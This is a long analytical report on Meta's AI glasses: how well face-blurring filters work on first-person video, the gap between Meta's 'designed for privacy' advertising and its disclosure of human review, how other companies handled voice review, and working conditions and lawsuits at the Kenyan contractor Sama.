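Low precision is a nuisance for a company training an assistant, since the filter may blur the object the wearer asked about. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RoboCap-10k*, a release of 10,000 hours of video from hat-mounted cameras worn by people at work. False alarms in such video often hide the hands or the object they are holding, so the researchers chose the stricter of two settings, which catches fewer faces, and caught some of the missed faces by other means.

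In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested EgoBlur on street recordings containing 349 faces. They counted a face as protected if the software blurred at least 80% of the box around it. The table shows their results alongside those of two detectors on the workplace video. EgoBlur's precision is an approximation calculated from the numbers of protected faces and false alarms.

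| Detector | Footage | Setting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur | Street | Strict (0.9, the default) | 42.7% | about 98% |
| EgoBlur | Street | Loose (0.5) | 59.9% | about 59% |
| Hughes and colleagues' own | First-person, at work | Strict | 77.3% | 92.4% |
| Hughes and colleagues' own | First-person, at work | Loose | 87.7% | 77.4% |
| RetinaFace | First-person, at work | Strict | 25.1% | 79.6% |
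| RetinaFace | First-person, at work | Loose | 29.8% | 54.0% |

EgoBlur's very poor scores come from images taken by cameras on a car and on a small vehicle in a bicycle lane, and some of the faces are behind glass or partly hidden. The 2023 paper reported recall above 90% on benchmarks that it called challenging. The default threshold also strongly affects the scores. Another free tool, deface, protected 96.6% of the same faces at its own default setting, but it produced 414 false alarms, compared with EgoBlur's three. A company that cared mainly about privacy could accept the false alarms.

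The share of faces RetinaFace detects depends heavily on the footage. It caught under 30% of faces in the workplace video, but *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), another collection of first-person video, reports that it caught over 99% in a sample of typical frames. Hughes and colleagues explain that ordinary detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level, while their hat cameras often film faces from above, distorted near the edge of a fisheye lens. Even if Meta published a recall figure, it would mean little without a description of the footage used to measure it.

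The filter must also blur detected faces heavily enough to make them unrecognizable. When Buettner and colleagues blurred faces lightly, face recognition software still matched 49.8% of them to the right original in one set of images and 57.0% in another. The software had the original pictures for comparison, which an annotator would not, but someone who already knows the person might recognize them without the originals.

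### Why a small error rate can still expose faces

Video gives a detector many chances to fail. As an illustration, suppose it misses a face in 1% of frames and that each miss is independent of the others. A face that stays in view for ten seconds, at 30 frames a second, appears in 300 frames. The chance that the detector catches it every time is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance that at least one frame exposes the face is therefore

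1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

On average, only three frames are exposed, a tenth of a second in total. An annotator might not notice them during playback but could see them after pausing to draw a box.

In real footage, misses are correlated because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A detector that fails on a face in shadow will probably fail on it in the next frame too. At the extreme, it might miss one face in a hundred for the whole clip and never miss the others. The average miss rate would still be 1%, but a face's chance of exposure would fall from 95% to 1%, and an exposed face would be visible for the full ten seconds.

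It is more realistic to assume that the miss rate varies with lighting. Suppose 95% of clips are well lit and have a miss rate of 0.1% per frame, while the other 5% are dark and have a miss rate of 18.1%. The average is again 1%. If misses within each clip are independent, about 26% of the well-lit clips and practically all the dark ones expose the face at least once, or roughly 30% of clips overall. Most of the exposed frames are in the dark clips.

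Published tests show the same unevenness. In *The Visual Experience Dataset*, recall was over 99% in typical frames but "over 87%" in an audit of about 3,000 of the most challenging sessions. Hughes and colleagues' detector, at its strict setting, caught 77.3% of all faces but only 51.1% of the smallest. *EgoEMS* (2025), a project that recorded emergency medical work, warns that EgoBlur may miss faces partly hidden or seen from the side.

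These weaknesses particularly affect private scenes. A bedroom at night is dim, and glasses lying on a table record the room from an odd angle. A person undressing may have their face turned away, at the edge of the picture or behind a piece of clothing. The filter could therefore work very well on footage of streets and restaurants but much worse on the clips that the annotators found most disturbing.

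Some systems use other frames of the video to blur faces the detector missed. Hughes and colleagues link detections into tracks and carry the blur forward and backward, so a face missed in one frame is still covered if the detector caught it in a nearby frame. *EgoEMS* adds a similar second stage after EgoBlur. Tracking fails if the detector never finds the face, and it can't help with an ordinary visual query, since a still picture has no neighbouring frames.

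The annotators didn't say how often the filter misses faces, just as they gave no rate for the intimate clips, so we can't tell from their testimony whether Meta's filter is good or bad by the standards of the field. Someone who handles 200 pictures a day, each with one face, would see about two uncovered faces if the filter caught 99% of faces and 40 if it caught 80%.

### What blurring faces leaves visible

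Even if the filter covered every face, most of what the workers described would remain visible, because the filter targets faces. If someone walks naked through a bedroom and the software covers their face, the reviewer still sees their body and the room. Annotators told the newspapers that intimate details remained in the images, according to UploadVR.

It is unclear whether Meta's filter blurs anything besides faces and number plates. In its account of the former employee, Help Net Security mentions "certain faces and bodies" becoming visible in difficult light, so the filter may be meant to blur bodies too. Meta has not publicly confirmed this. EgoBlur doesn't blur bodies, because Meta trained its models to find only faces and vehicle number plates.

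Bank cards are a more awkward case for Meta. They usually show the owner's name, which makes them identifying information in any ordinary sense, yet the workers still saw them. The filter may not be designed to detect cards, or it may be designed to detect them but fail. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the two problems would need different fixes.

Blurring also doesn't affect sound. Vetted contractors and some Meta employees review stored voice recordings, partly to check how well the assistant handles dialects and accents. Software could disguise the voices, but a heavy disguise might also remove the accents reviewers are supposed to judge. Speakers who give their name or address would be identifiable even with a disguised voice.

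Context can also identify people, even when every face is blurred. Suppose a clip of a kitchen shows an envelope with a surname on it, a child's school jumper and a recognisable church outside the window, and somebody calls the wearer by their first name. Each detail fits many people, but together they may fit only one household. A neighbour could recognise the kitchen even without these details.

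Face blurring protects the wearer least, because their face is rarely in the frame. The recording still includes their home, voice, hands and post. *EgoVeil* (2026), a paper on privacy in first-person video, cites both earlier research on what such video reveals about the wearer and a study that found blurring inadequate for video calls from home. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have looked for a biometric signature in first-person footage.

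An annotator in Nairobi is unlikely to know the people in a clip or have any reason to look for them. They would be much more likely to be identified if clips leaked to people who knew them. But a person filmed undressing is harmed even if nobody learns their name, because a stranger has watched them without their consent, and removing identifying information doesn't prevent that.

### Technical remedies and their costs

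The obvious fix is a second filter that discards whole pictures containing nudity or documents before anyone reviews them. Its large advantage over blurring is that Meta can tolerate false alarms. Suppose 200 of a million pictures are intimate, and the filter catches 95% of those but also discards 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 190 intimate pictures, miss ten, and discard about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the discarded pictures would be intimate, yet Meta would keep 99% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning favours a very cautious threshold whenever pictures are plentiful.

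Meta would lose more by excluding documents from review than by excluding nudity, because wearers ask the assistant to read documents. If reviewers never see a document, they can't tell Meta when the assistant misreads one. Meta could preserve much of the benefit of reviewing documents by asking paid testers to photograph invented letters and bank cards. Engadget advises wearers to avoid the AI features around documents that contain personal details.

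Building a nudity screen may require people to look at intimate pictures. Hughes and colleagues used human labels on roughly 1,000 hours of video just to find faces. A screen trained on real bedroom footage would need annotators to label some of it, which would repeat the original intrusion to prevent later ones.

Meta can avoid part of this by starting from the software that enforces its nudity rules on Facebook and Instagram. Newer models can also find things from a written description. Buettner and colleagues prompted Meta's SAM 3 with words such as "face" and "license plate" and, without further training, protected 97.1% of the faces in recordings where EgoBlur protected 42.7% at its default setting. They had tuned their thresholds on those recordings, but they also reached 97.8% on a separate public collection of driving images. Their system takes about three seconds per frame on one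 powerful graphics card, or 15 minutes for a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second. Review can wait that long, so the expense is mostly computing. Testing would have to show whether "naked person" or "bank card" works as well as "face", and if the tests used real footage, someone would again have to check the mistakes.

Blurring faces on the wearer's phone or glasses before upload would protect people earlier, because Meta would never receive the unblurred faces. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* documentation, EgoBlur's face and number plate models take up about 400 megabytes each. That is manageable for a recent phone but a lot for a pair of glasses. Blurring a picture before the assistant answers a question about it could also spoil the answer, for example when a blind wearer asks whether the person opposite is smiling.

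*An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* describes more drastic designs. One shuts off the video when it detects sensitive content and uses the wearer's eye movements to decide when to restart, which requires extra cameras pointed at the eyes. Another reduces the resolution so far that software can recognise an activity but little else, which would not suit an assistant that has to read menus. Researchers monitoring people's diets tried replacing each picture with a detailed written description. A reviewer would then see no naked body, but could not check whether the description was right. Meta's new opt-out doesn't cover AI-written descriptions of pictures, according to The News International, so a wearer who refuses storage of the image may still leave a text version behind.

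Meta may be considering a design that leaves no raw footage for contractors to review. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta was testing prototype glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, without Meta storing the raw material. The drawback is that the glasses would always be recording, and executives had discussed leaving the capture LED off while they did.

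Reviewing only clips that people volunteer is technically the simplest remedy, and Meta already does something close to this in its research programme. According to Meta's *Project Aria Glasses*, participants are trained before they record, and the training tells them to stay out of places such as restrooms and locker rooms. They can also delete segments before uploading the rest for blurring. Owners of the consumer glasses get no such training and may not know that a clip exists.

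Volunteered footage is less varied. Every wearer in *RoboCap-10k* signed a consent form and received extra pay, and the footage largely lacks household and personal activities, which an assistant meant for use at home needs to see. Volunteered clips would still need a filter to protect any partners and guests who appear in them.

Synthetic data can replace all of a picture or only part of it. In an optional step, Buettner and colleagues paint an artificial face over each blurred head, matching the direction the person was looking. This keeps the picture more useful for training than blurring does. They ran software that locates people's joints and facial features, and scored how closely its results on the altered pictures matched those on the originals. On their own recordings, the score was 54.1% with blurring and 79.6% with artificial faces. The step adds about four seconds per frame and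 leaves any face the detector missed visible.

Meta could train a nudity filter on fully generated scenes, without showing annotators real customers. It could produce as many dark bedrooms and tilted views as it needed, with labels already attached. Generated scenes are less useful for checking the assistant's answers, because the questions and homes in them might not match those of real wearers.

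## What Meta told buyers and how it answered the reports

Meta has continued to include customers' own pictures in its review process instead of relying only on volunteers or generated scenes. Its terms disclosed that people might review what customers sent to its AI, but its advertising gave a different impression.

### The promise of control

When the Swedish investigation came out, Meta was advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", a headline on its web page about the glasses and privacy. Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), on behalf of American buyers suing Meta, reproduces the slogan and notes that the lawyers visited the page on 4 March, five days after the investigation's publication.

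On the same page, Meta told buyers "You're in control of your data and content" and said the settings let them decide what to share and when. In its official Amazon store, Meta promised that the glasses "put you in control of your privacy". The lawyers have an interest in how a court interprets these statements, but they supplied screenshots and web addresses, so the wording is hard to dispute.

Meta came closer to the subject of human review in a passage under the words "Built for your privacy and others' too", where it repeated its promise to remove identifying details when wearers use the camera for AI features. The promise could suggest that someone would look at the pictures afterwards, but the passage did not mention contractors.

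Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also stressed users' control in a September 2025 interview that the lawyers cite. Asked about a future in which AI glasses see and hear everything their owners do, he doubted that they would see everything and said they would not necessarily retain what their sensors saw. He said "giving people control over that" was important. By then, Meta was already storing the pictures that wearers took for its assistant.

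### From the slogan to the clause

New owners can easily misread the privacy choice they make at setup. It covers only device data, which Meta says it uses to improve its products, so an owner who declined could reasonably think they had refused to help improve them. But in the United States, Meta may use pictures from the assistant for that purpose whatever the owner chose.

The table lists Meta's statements to buyers, from the slogan to the sentence that discloses human review. Outlets including Business Standard (2026), an Indian newspaper, quoted that sentence after the investigation.

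| Where the buyer looks | What Meta discloses about pictures sent to the assistant | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy page, March 2026 | Meta takes steps such as removing identifying details | Absent from the lines the lawyers quote |
| Choice at setup | Nothing, because the choice concerns device data | Not covered |
| US wearables privacy policy, October 2025 | Meta may use them to improve its products and AI models, and may share them with third parties | "Trained reviewers" appear in the passages on voice |
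| Meta AI terms | Meta reviews what users send to its AI "in some cases" | Review may be "automated or manual (human)" |

The clause is therefore two documents away from the slogan, and a buyer could easily miss it. The buyer would first have to open the wearables policy, which Meta combines with its policy for virtual reality headsets, and scroll past the section on headsets to the one on glasses. The passage there on improving products does not mention the AI terms. The link to those terms is in the next part, in a sentence about sharing questions and photos with third parties. After following it, the buyer would still have to find the clause and realise that it applied to pictures from the glasses as well as typed messages.

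Buyers could have found the AI terms more quickly by asking in a shop, if they had a reason to ask and staff answered well. Sunglass Hut's briefing tells staff that these terms also describe what Meta collects.

The clause does not specify who the reviewers are, which countries they work in or how long a reviewed picture is kept, and "in some cases" does not indicate how many pictures are reviewed. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?*, a legal commentary on the American lawsuit, finds similar gaps in the wearables policy. The policy's passage on reviewers appears to cover only voice services, and the policy does not specify how long Meta keeps the data, how much of it people review or who has access.

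Meta discloses more about its review of voice recordings than of pictures. Its *AI GLASSES LEGAL* describes voice reviewers as "vetted and trained personnel" who are bound by strict privacy requirements and work on monitored systems. Meta also changes the pitch of recordings before review. For pictures, which can reveal much more, buyers had only the general promise to remove identifying details.

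Meta's disclosure about "Product Data" comes closest to a general retention rule for the glasses, but it covers technical data, not pictures. Meta says it keeps this data for as long as it needs to, deciding "on a case-by-case basis".

The headset part of Meta's UK policy is clear about when Meta reviews recordings of users. Meta's virtual worlds record the last few minutes of everyone's interactions in case someone wants to report abuse. Meta writes, "We do not review these recordings unless you submit a report," and adds that it deletes unreported recordings on a rolling basis. Two equally clear sentences about pictures from the glasses would have answered most of the questions that the Swedish investigation raised.

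### What shop staff told customers

Many buyers get their glasses from an optician, so they never see Meta's privacy page. Synsam Group, a Swedish optical chain, launched Ray-Ban Meta in 200 stores across the Nordic countries. Its announcement called the glasses a "connected lifestyle tool" that combines style and vision correction with smart technology.

Reporters on the Swedish investigation visited ten shops in Stockholm and Gothenburg to find out what customers would be told about privacy. Sales staff gave contradictory answers, according to Help Net Security. Ten visits are too few to estimate how often shops misinform people, but contradictory answers can't all be true, so some customers who asked would have left with a false idea of where their data goes.

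The staff were probably not trying to deceive anyone, since the true answer depends on whether a photo is kept in the gallery, kept in cloud storage or taken for the assistant. A salesperson who said that photos stay on the owner's phone would be right about gallery photos but wrong about pictures taken for the assistant.

Sunglass Hut, which EssilorLuxottica owns, has since told its staff how to answer if asked whether moderators review what the glasses record, "including private moments". The suggested answer in its 2026 briefing is that media stays on the user's device unless the user shares it, that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and that Meta filters this data first, which is more than Meta's advertising disclosed.

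However, the briefing also gives staff the goal of acknowledging the customer's concern honestly and "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED" as the customer's confidence builds. A customer who asks about reviewers should therefore get a correct answer and then hear a good deal about those two subjects. Meta has the most reassuring things to say about them, but neither has much to do with contractors looking at pictures from the assistant.

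### Meta's replies from February to October

Meta knew about the story well before it came out. The Swedish newspapers sent Meta questions and waited two months for a reply, which did not address what they had asked.

In early March, after the story had spread, Meta was more specific and told The Telegraph that contractors sometimes review filtered data. Figueiredo and Brandstätter reported that the British and Irish data protection authorities had written to the company by 5 March. Meta also updated its statement to the BBC. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reproduced a version in which Meta first assures users that media stays on the device unless they share it, before discussing contractors.

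That statement became Meta's standard answer. Sunglass Hut's script contains almost the same sentences, as does the reply a Meta spokesperson gave Engadget in August. The spokesperson added that "many other companies" do the same. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, held a question-and-answer session about the glasses in mid-March, and Gizmodo criticised him for not using it to address what reviewers had seen.

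Meta's standard answer is also hard to reconcile with how it describes the camera elsewhere. When asked about contractors, Meta refers to users sharing "media they've captured", and it includes pictures taken for AI features. But Meta's paper on bystanders calls the use of the camera for those features "fundamentally different" from traditional photography, as part of its case for leaving the capture LED off. A wearer who asks what a sign means probably doesn't think of it as capturing or sharing media.

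In its July answers to common questions, Meta told wearers that "You, and only you" can see their photos and videos unless they share them. It listed using Meta AI as one way of sharing. The answers did not mention human review, although Meta had been confirming the practice to journalists since March.

Meta has also rewritten the web page that carried the slogan. The page is now headlined "Privacy, built in every pair" and deals entirely with the capture LED. It mentions a safeguard against physical tampering that Meta announced in July, so the rewrite probably dates from then or later. Meta has dropped the broad promise of control, which makes the page harder to call misleading. But it has also dropped the sentence about removing identifying details, so buyers now learn less about the assistant from the page than they did in March.

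Meta's most important change was the opt-out setting it introduced in September. Fortune reported that month that Meta would fight the allegations against it.

Meta still seems to use human review. Ars Technica reported that Meta ended its contract with Sama about two months after the investigation, but in its August statement Meta still referred to contractors in the present tense, so other firms are presumably doing the work. Meta's privacy policy still does not match its public statements. In the October UK version, Meta still mentions reviewers in the passages on voice, but for pictures it refers readers to its online Privacy Centre.

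### Meta's case at its strongest

Meta has a reasonable defence, because it did disclose human review. Its AI terms plainly use the word "human", and it had also mentioned "trained reviewers" in a published FAQ for an early version of visual queries. *Eyes Wide Open?*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, records Meta's position that its privacy notice tells users human review may occur. Some journalists more or less agreed. TechRadar began its report by recalling that Meta had "warned us" it could see footage from the glasses.

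Human review also helps correct the assistant's mistakes. Suppose a blind wearer asks the assistant to read the dose on a medicine bottle, and it reads 50 milligrams as 5. The wearer can't see the mistake, and software that makes such mistakes is bad at detecting them. A person who sees both the label and the answer can catch the error, and the correction may protect later wearers. Meta filters the pictures first and says it shows reviewers only a portion of them. Using the assistant is optional, and photos taken for the gallery don't enter the review process.

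The plaintiffs overstate their case in places. Clarkson Law Firm writes that Meta "never disclosed" that recordings were not private, which is hard to reconcile with the clause in the AI terms. The firm also says every recording and photo goes to Meta's servers for AI training, but Meta's policies exclude ordinary gallery pictures unless the wearer sends them somewhere.

The better criticism is that Meta disclosed human review in the wrong place. Gizmodo accuses Meta of burying something undesirable in its terms to protect itself legally. The evidence doesn't go that far, because most technology companies put such clauses in their terms and Meta's motive is unknown. But the effect on buyers is the same whatever the motive. Meta mentioned control in the headline and human review in a linked document, and it could predict that more people would read the headline.

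The filter supports Meta's defence less than the company implies, because blurring a face leaves a naked body visible. It is also much harder to see what Meta gained from showing annotators someone undressing than from showing them pictures of labels and menus, where the usefulness of review is not in dispute.

### What Apple, Google and Amazon did

The claim that many other companies use human reviewers is true, and their reviewers have also come across intimate material. In July 2019 The Guardian reported that contractors grading Siri recordings had heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. The same month the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that contractors were listening to recordings from Google's assistant, some of which had started by accident. Bloomberg had published its report on Amazon's Echo speakers in April.

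Apple suspended its review programme within about a week of the Guardian report. By the end of August it had apologised and promised to stop keeping recordings by default, to limit human review to audio from users who opted in, and to let only its own employees listen to it. Google paused its reviews and later asked users to choose whether to take part. Amazon kept reviewing by default but let users opt out.

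Bloomberg reported in August 2019 that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had also paid contractors to transcribe voice chats from Messenger. The company said it had paused the practice. Meta had therefore seen first-hand how people react when they learn that strangers have been listening to them, four years before it began selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

In January 2025 Apple repeated that it keeps Siri recordings only from users who opt in. Google was reviewing some Gemini conversations by default in 2025. Its privacy notice warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and said that Google could keep reviewed conversations for up to three years. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo owners keep their recordings off its servers, though they could still tell Amazon not to save the recordings.

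Meta is right that human review is common, but in March 2026 it gave wearers less choice about review of their pictures than Apple or Amazon had offered for voice recordings since 2019. Its September setting, which is on unless the wearer turns it off, gives wearers roughly the choice Amazon offered seven years earlier. Google's notice shows that a company can review conversations by default and still tell users plainly that it does.

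Most of these precedents also concern sound. An accidental Siri recording might catch a few seconds of conversation, which can be very private, but an accidental picture can show a person's body, their home and the post on their table, and the wearer may not know the camera took it. Rules that were barely acceptable for voice recordings may not be good enough for a camera in a bedroom.

### Whether a linked clause is adequate notice

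Meta's critics and defenders agree on most of the facts about the clause but disagree about what counts as informing buyers. Meta's view is that a company gives notice when it publishes accurate terms and the customer accepts them. Clarkson Law Firm argues that the test is what a reasonable buyer would expect. The firm writes that such a buyer might assume that software analyses the pictures, but would not expect strangers abroad to watch intimate moments.

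There is little evidence of what buyers believed. The complaint has nineteen named plaintiffs, who bought their glasses from Meta, Ray-Ban's online store and chains such as Sunglass Hut and LensCrafters. Each says they noticed no disclaimer that contradicted the advertising, but their statements are nearly identical and their lawyers evidently drafted them. DIGIT reports that several annotators thought wearers clearly did not realise they were sharing their recordings, but the annotators were judging from the footage alone. A survey of owners would be better evidence than the plaintiffs' statements or the annotators' impressions.

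A clause of this kind suits a chatbot much better than a camera. Someone typing a message can leave out anything they don't want a stranger to read. A wearer who asks the glasses about a plant may also send images of the pill bottle beside it and the child on the sofa without noticing either. Even a wearer who had read the terms would need to remember them before asking a question in the bedroom.

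Engadget notes that Meta doesn't make human review clear when wearers use the camera with the assistant. A single spoken sentence the first time they do so, such as "People may review this picture to improve Meta AI", would take little effort and would reach the people affected, including blind wearers who are unlikely to find a clause two documents away. Meta could object that constant warnings stop working, as it has argued about a light that blinks all the time. That is a fair objection to a warning with every question, but not to a message played once. Without such a message, the clause formally counts as disclosure but gives most wearers little practical warning.

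### Accepting terms for other people

Meta's terms would reach only the wearer, however clear they were. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, asks whether a company that promises a product "designed for privacy" is protecting the privacy of the wearer, the platform or everyone else. Meta's advertising also promised privacy to bystanders, with the line "Built for your privacy and others' too".

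Chandra Balderson of West Virginia, one of the plaintiffs, bought the glasses as a gift for her husband, who had asked for them. According to the complaint, she later used them herself, and he also recorded her with them. She says she relied on Meta's advertising when she bought them. But if her husband accepted Meta's terms when he set up the glasses, he agreed only for himself, and a wife who had not bought them would not even have seen the advertising.

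Sunglass Hut's briefing places the responsibility on wearers, who must get people's consent before taking a photo or video and should not record in private spaces without permission. This advice is sensible for deliberate photos but less practical for visual queries, which take a second and may catch people in the background. Wearers can't follow it when the glasses activate by accident, because they don't know they are taking a picture.

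The best argument for Meta is that people have always appeared in other people's pictures. Anyone who uploads holiday photos sends a company the faces of friends and strangers, usually without asking them. A law requiring every bystander's consent would rule out cloud storage as well as smart glasses. Meta can also say that its filter exists partly for bystanders, who benefit even if they don't know about it.

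But a phone is easier to notice, because its owner generally has to hold it up and point it, while Meta says most models of the glasses show no light during an ordinary visual query. People who upload a photo to cloud storage also do not normally expect a contractor to label it. European law also requires that people be told who receives their personal data. A clause that only the wearer accepts does little to meet that duty for anyone else.

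The failure to inform wearers makes the problem worse for bystanders. A partner who agrees to be photographed has not agreed to let a contractor look at the picture unless the wearer explained that this might happen, and a wearer who never found the clause could not have explained it.

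## Working conditions at Sama and the end of its Meta contract

Annotators in Nairobi could have explained to wearers what Meta's terms left vague, but Sama's confidentiality agreements, office cameras and phone ban discouraged them from talking. They also believed they would lose their jobs if they asked questions.

### Shifts, pay and contracts

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes the night shift routine of a woman, identified as Grace, who worked on Meta's AI products at Sama. She arrived at 10 p.m., checked in with a biometric scan and opened Zoho, the software Sama used to monitor attendance. Until she logged off at 6 a.m., Meta's own tracking system recorded everything from her bathroom breaks to her productivity.

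Thirty former Sama workers have since sued Meta and Sama, and some of the documents they filed concern working hours. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that one schedule gave an employee seven hours of work, a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for well-being. By 14 January 2026, working time was to rise to eight hours and 26 minutes and the break to shrink to 30 minutes. If working time excluded breaks and well-being time, the shift grew from 8 hours 14 minutes to at least 8 hours 56 minutes. That is consistent with one worker's complaint that shifts went from eight hours to nine, although he dated the change to June 2026, after Sama had cut the jobs.

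Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that grades employers, gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. Its assessment covers all of Sama's work in Kenya and Uganda, not just the glasses. One man said supervisors controlled even toilet visits. An image annotator said that after a shift "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". Sama did not give Fairwork access to its offices or approve a survey of all staff. So the researchers found their 32 interviewees through unions, worker organisations and a public call, which may have attracted people with complaints. Fairwork also withholds a point whenever it lacks evidence, so a low score does not prove that Sama broke a rule.

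Since August 2025, Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya has been 30,805 shillings, about $238. Grace said she earned 30,000 before tax, probably a rounded version of the same figure. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum, and on time. Sama says it sets salaries by the Anker method, a standard way of calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding dependants.

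The pay was still better than what most applicants could find elsewhere. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned 37% more a month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years. Staff at Sama's centre earned about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. The trial suggests that workers who found the salary too low to live on still had good reason to fear losing it.

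Sama's contracts added to the fear. As of October 2025, the company gave no worker a permanent contract, however long they had worked there, and matched contract lengths to clients' projects. The image annotator's contract came up for renewal every six months. Between contracts, workers could be "benched", which meant waiting without pay for a renewal that might not come. Sama paid no severance when it chose not to renew.

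A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could therefore let the worker's contract run out instead of dismissing them, and the worker would have great difficulty proving retaliation. Sama promised Fairwork that it would not consider workers' past complaints when deciding whether to renew their contracts, but it was still putting this into practice at the time of the assessment.

Sama stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software in 2023, adopted a policy that recognises the right to join a union, and began counting compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time. Its illness policy now covers mental health conditions caused by work, and staff on fixed-term contracts now have private health insurance.

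Sama employed counsellors in the office, but Grace did not trust them because she saw them having lunch with senior managers. Such distrust is a serious problem in this kind of work because the confidentiality agreement bars annotators from talking at home about disturbing things they have watched, so a counsellor may be the only person they are allowed to tell.

### Whom the secrecy protects

People who appear naked in clips have good reason to want strict rules in the annotators' office. A worker with a phone could easily photograph the screen, and the picture could circulate for years. The phone ban makes this difficult, and the office cameras deter people from trying. A confidentiality agreement also lets the employer act against a worker who recognises someone in a clip and tells others.

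Sama's rules went further than this. On 5 March 2026, six days after the Swedish investigation came out, a Sama representative told staff not to comment if a journalist asked about "Sama or any client-related work" and to notify their manager at once, according to documents in the suit that Muthoni describes. An exit form barred departing staff from disclosing anything about the company or their work for five years, including details such as shifts and pay that have no bearing on the privacy of the people filmed.

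The broad rules also protected Meta and Sama from scrutiny. Workers could not take out a clip to prove what they had seen, and anyone who described one risked being fired and possibly sued. This is partly why the public evidence consists of anonymous interviews.

A narrower agreement could forbid workers to copy footage or identify anyone in it, but let them describe the general kind of material to a lawyer, doctor, regulator or journalist. Sama could object that the line is hard to draw, since a detailed description of an unusual scene may identify the person in it. That is a reasonable argument for sending reports to a regulator or independent auditor first, but not for banning them. Sama had internal complaint channels, but some workers told Fairwork they feared that using them would put their contract renewal at risk.

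### Facebook moderation and the Kenyan lawsuits

Sama had been in conflict with its staff over its work for Meta for years before they reviewed footage from the glasses. It began labelling data for Meta in 2017. From 2019 it also ran a centre in Nairobi where staff moderated Facebook posts, including ones that showed killings, sexual abuse and other violence.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator there, led an attempt to form a union in 2019, and Sama fired him. According to Vota, the company wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. A month later lawyers for both companies asked the court to stop him from speaking publicly, according to an overview of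 the cases by Nothias, a New York University researcher.

Sama left content moderation in early 2023 and cut about 200 jobs. A group of moderators sued that March over their dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the contractor that took over, not to hire anyone from Sama. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts the original group at 43. Later counts range from 183 to 187, the figure given in TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024).

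Medical assessments of 144 moderators found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. These results are weak evidence about the annotators who worked on the glasses, because moderators spent their days on material that other people had reported as harmful, while annotators mostly saw ordinary scenes. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the moderators' claims and say they had professionals looking after workers' mental health. Sama has since said it regrets taking on the moderation work.

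The table includes a case over the war in Ethiopia. That case concerns Facebook's effect on its users, but Meta raises the same objection about Kenyan courts.

| Case | Started | Who is suing | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung | May 2022 | One former moderator, against Meta and Sama | The employment court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| War in Ethiopia | December 2022 | Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, against Meta | The High Court accepted the case in April 2025 and scheduled a hearing on new evidence for 12 November 2026 |
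| Dismissed moderators | March 2023 | About 185 people, against Meta, Sama and Majorel | Mediation failed in 2023; the employment court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| Workers dismissed in 2026 | Reported August 2026 | 30 former Sama workers, against Meta and Sama | The claims are untested |

### Does Meta answer for a contractor's staff?

The workers first have to persuade a Kenyan court that it can hear a claim against Meta. Meta argues that it cannot be sued in Kenya because it is not registered there, but judges have repeatedly rejected this argument. In Motaung's case, the employment court accepted in February 2023 that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both moderators' cases in September 2024. In the Ethiopian case, the High Court relied on the fact that Facebook had a content review centre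 in Nairobi when the petitioners filed (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

The High Court's reasoning may be less helpful to the workers dismissed in 2026 than the employment court's. Meta had ended its work with Sama in Nairobi by the time their suit became public, though it still sold advertising in Kenya.

The courts have not finally decided whether Meta is responsible for conditions at Sama, its contractor. In 2023, a judge provisionally held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. The court also ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. No trial has decided whether Meta was their employer, and the Court of Appeal's decision let the moderators pursue their case against Meta without finding it liable.

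Meta argues that Sama hired the workers, paid them and could discipline them, as any contractor does. Customers routinely set quality targets for suppliers without becoming the employer of the suppliers' staff. Meta would also have a good reason to keep sensitive footage inside its own software, since it would otherwise have to give copies to a contractor.

The workers' case depends on how much control Meta had. Grace says that "everything was on their software" and that Sama's side of the system only tracked time. If she is right, the reasoning about the moderators could also apply to the annotators, and it is hard to see how logging bathroom breaks would protect footage. But this is one person's account, and a court would want to know who set the targets and what happened to people who missed them.

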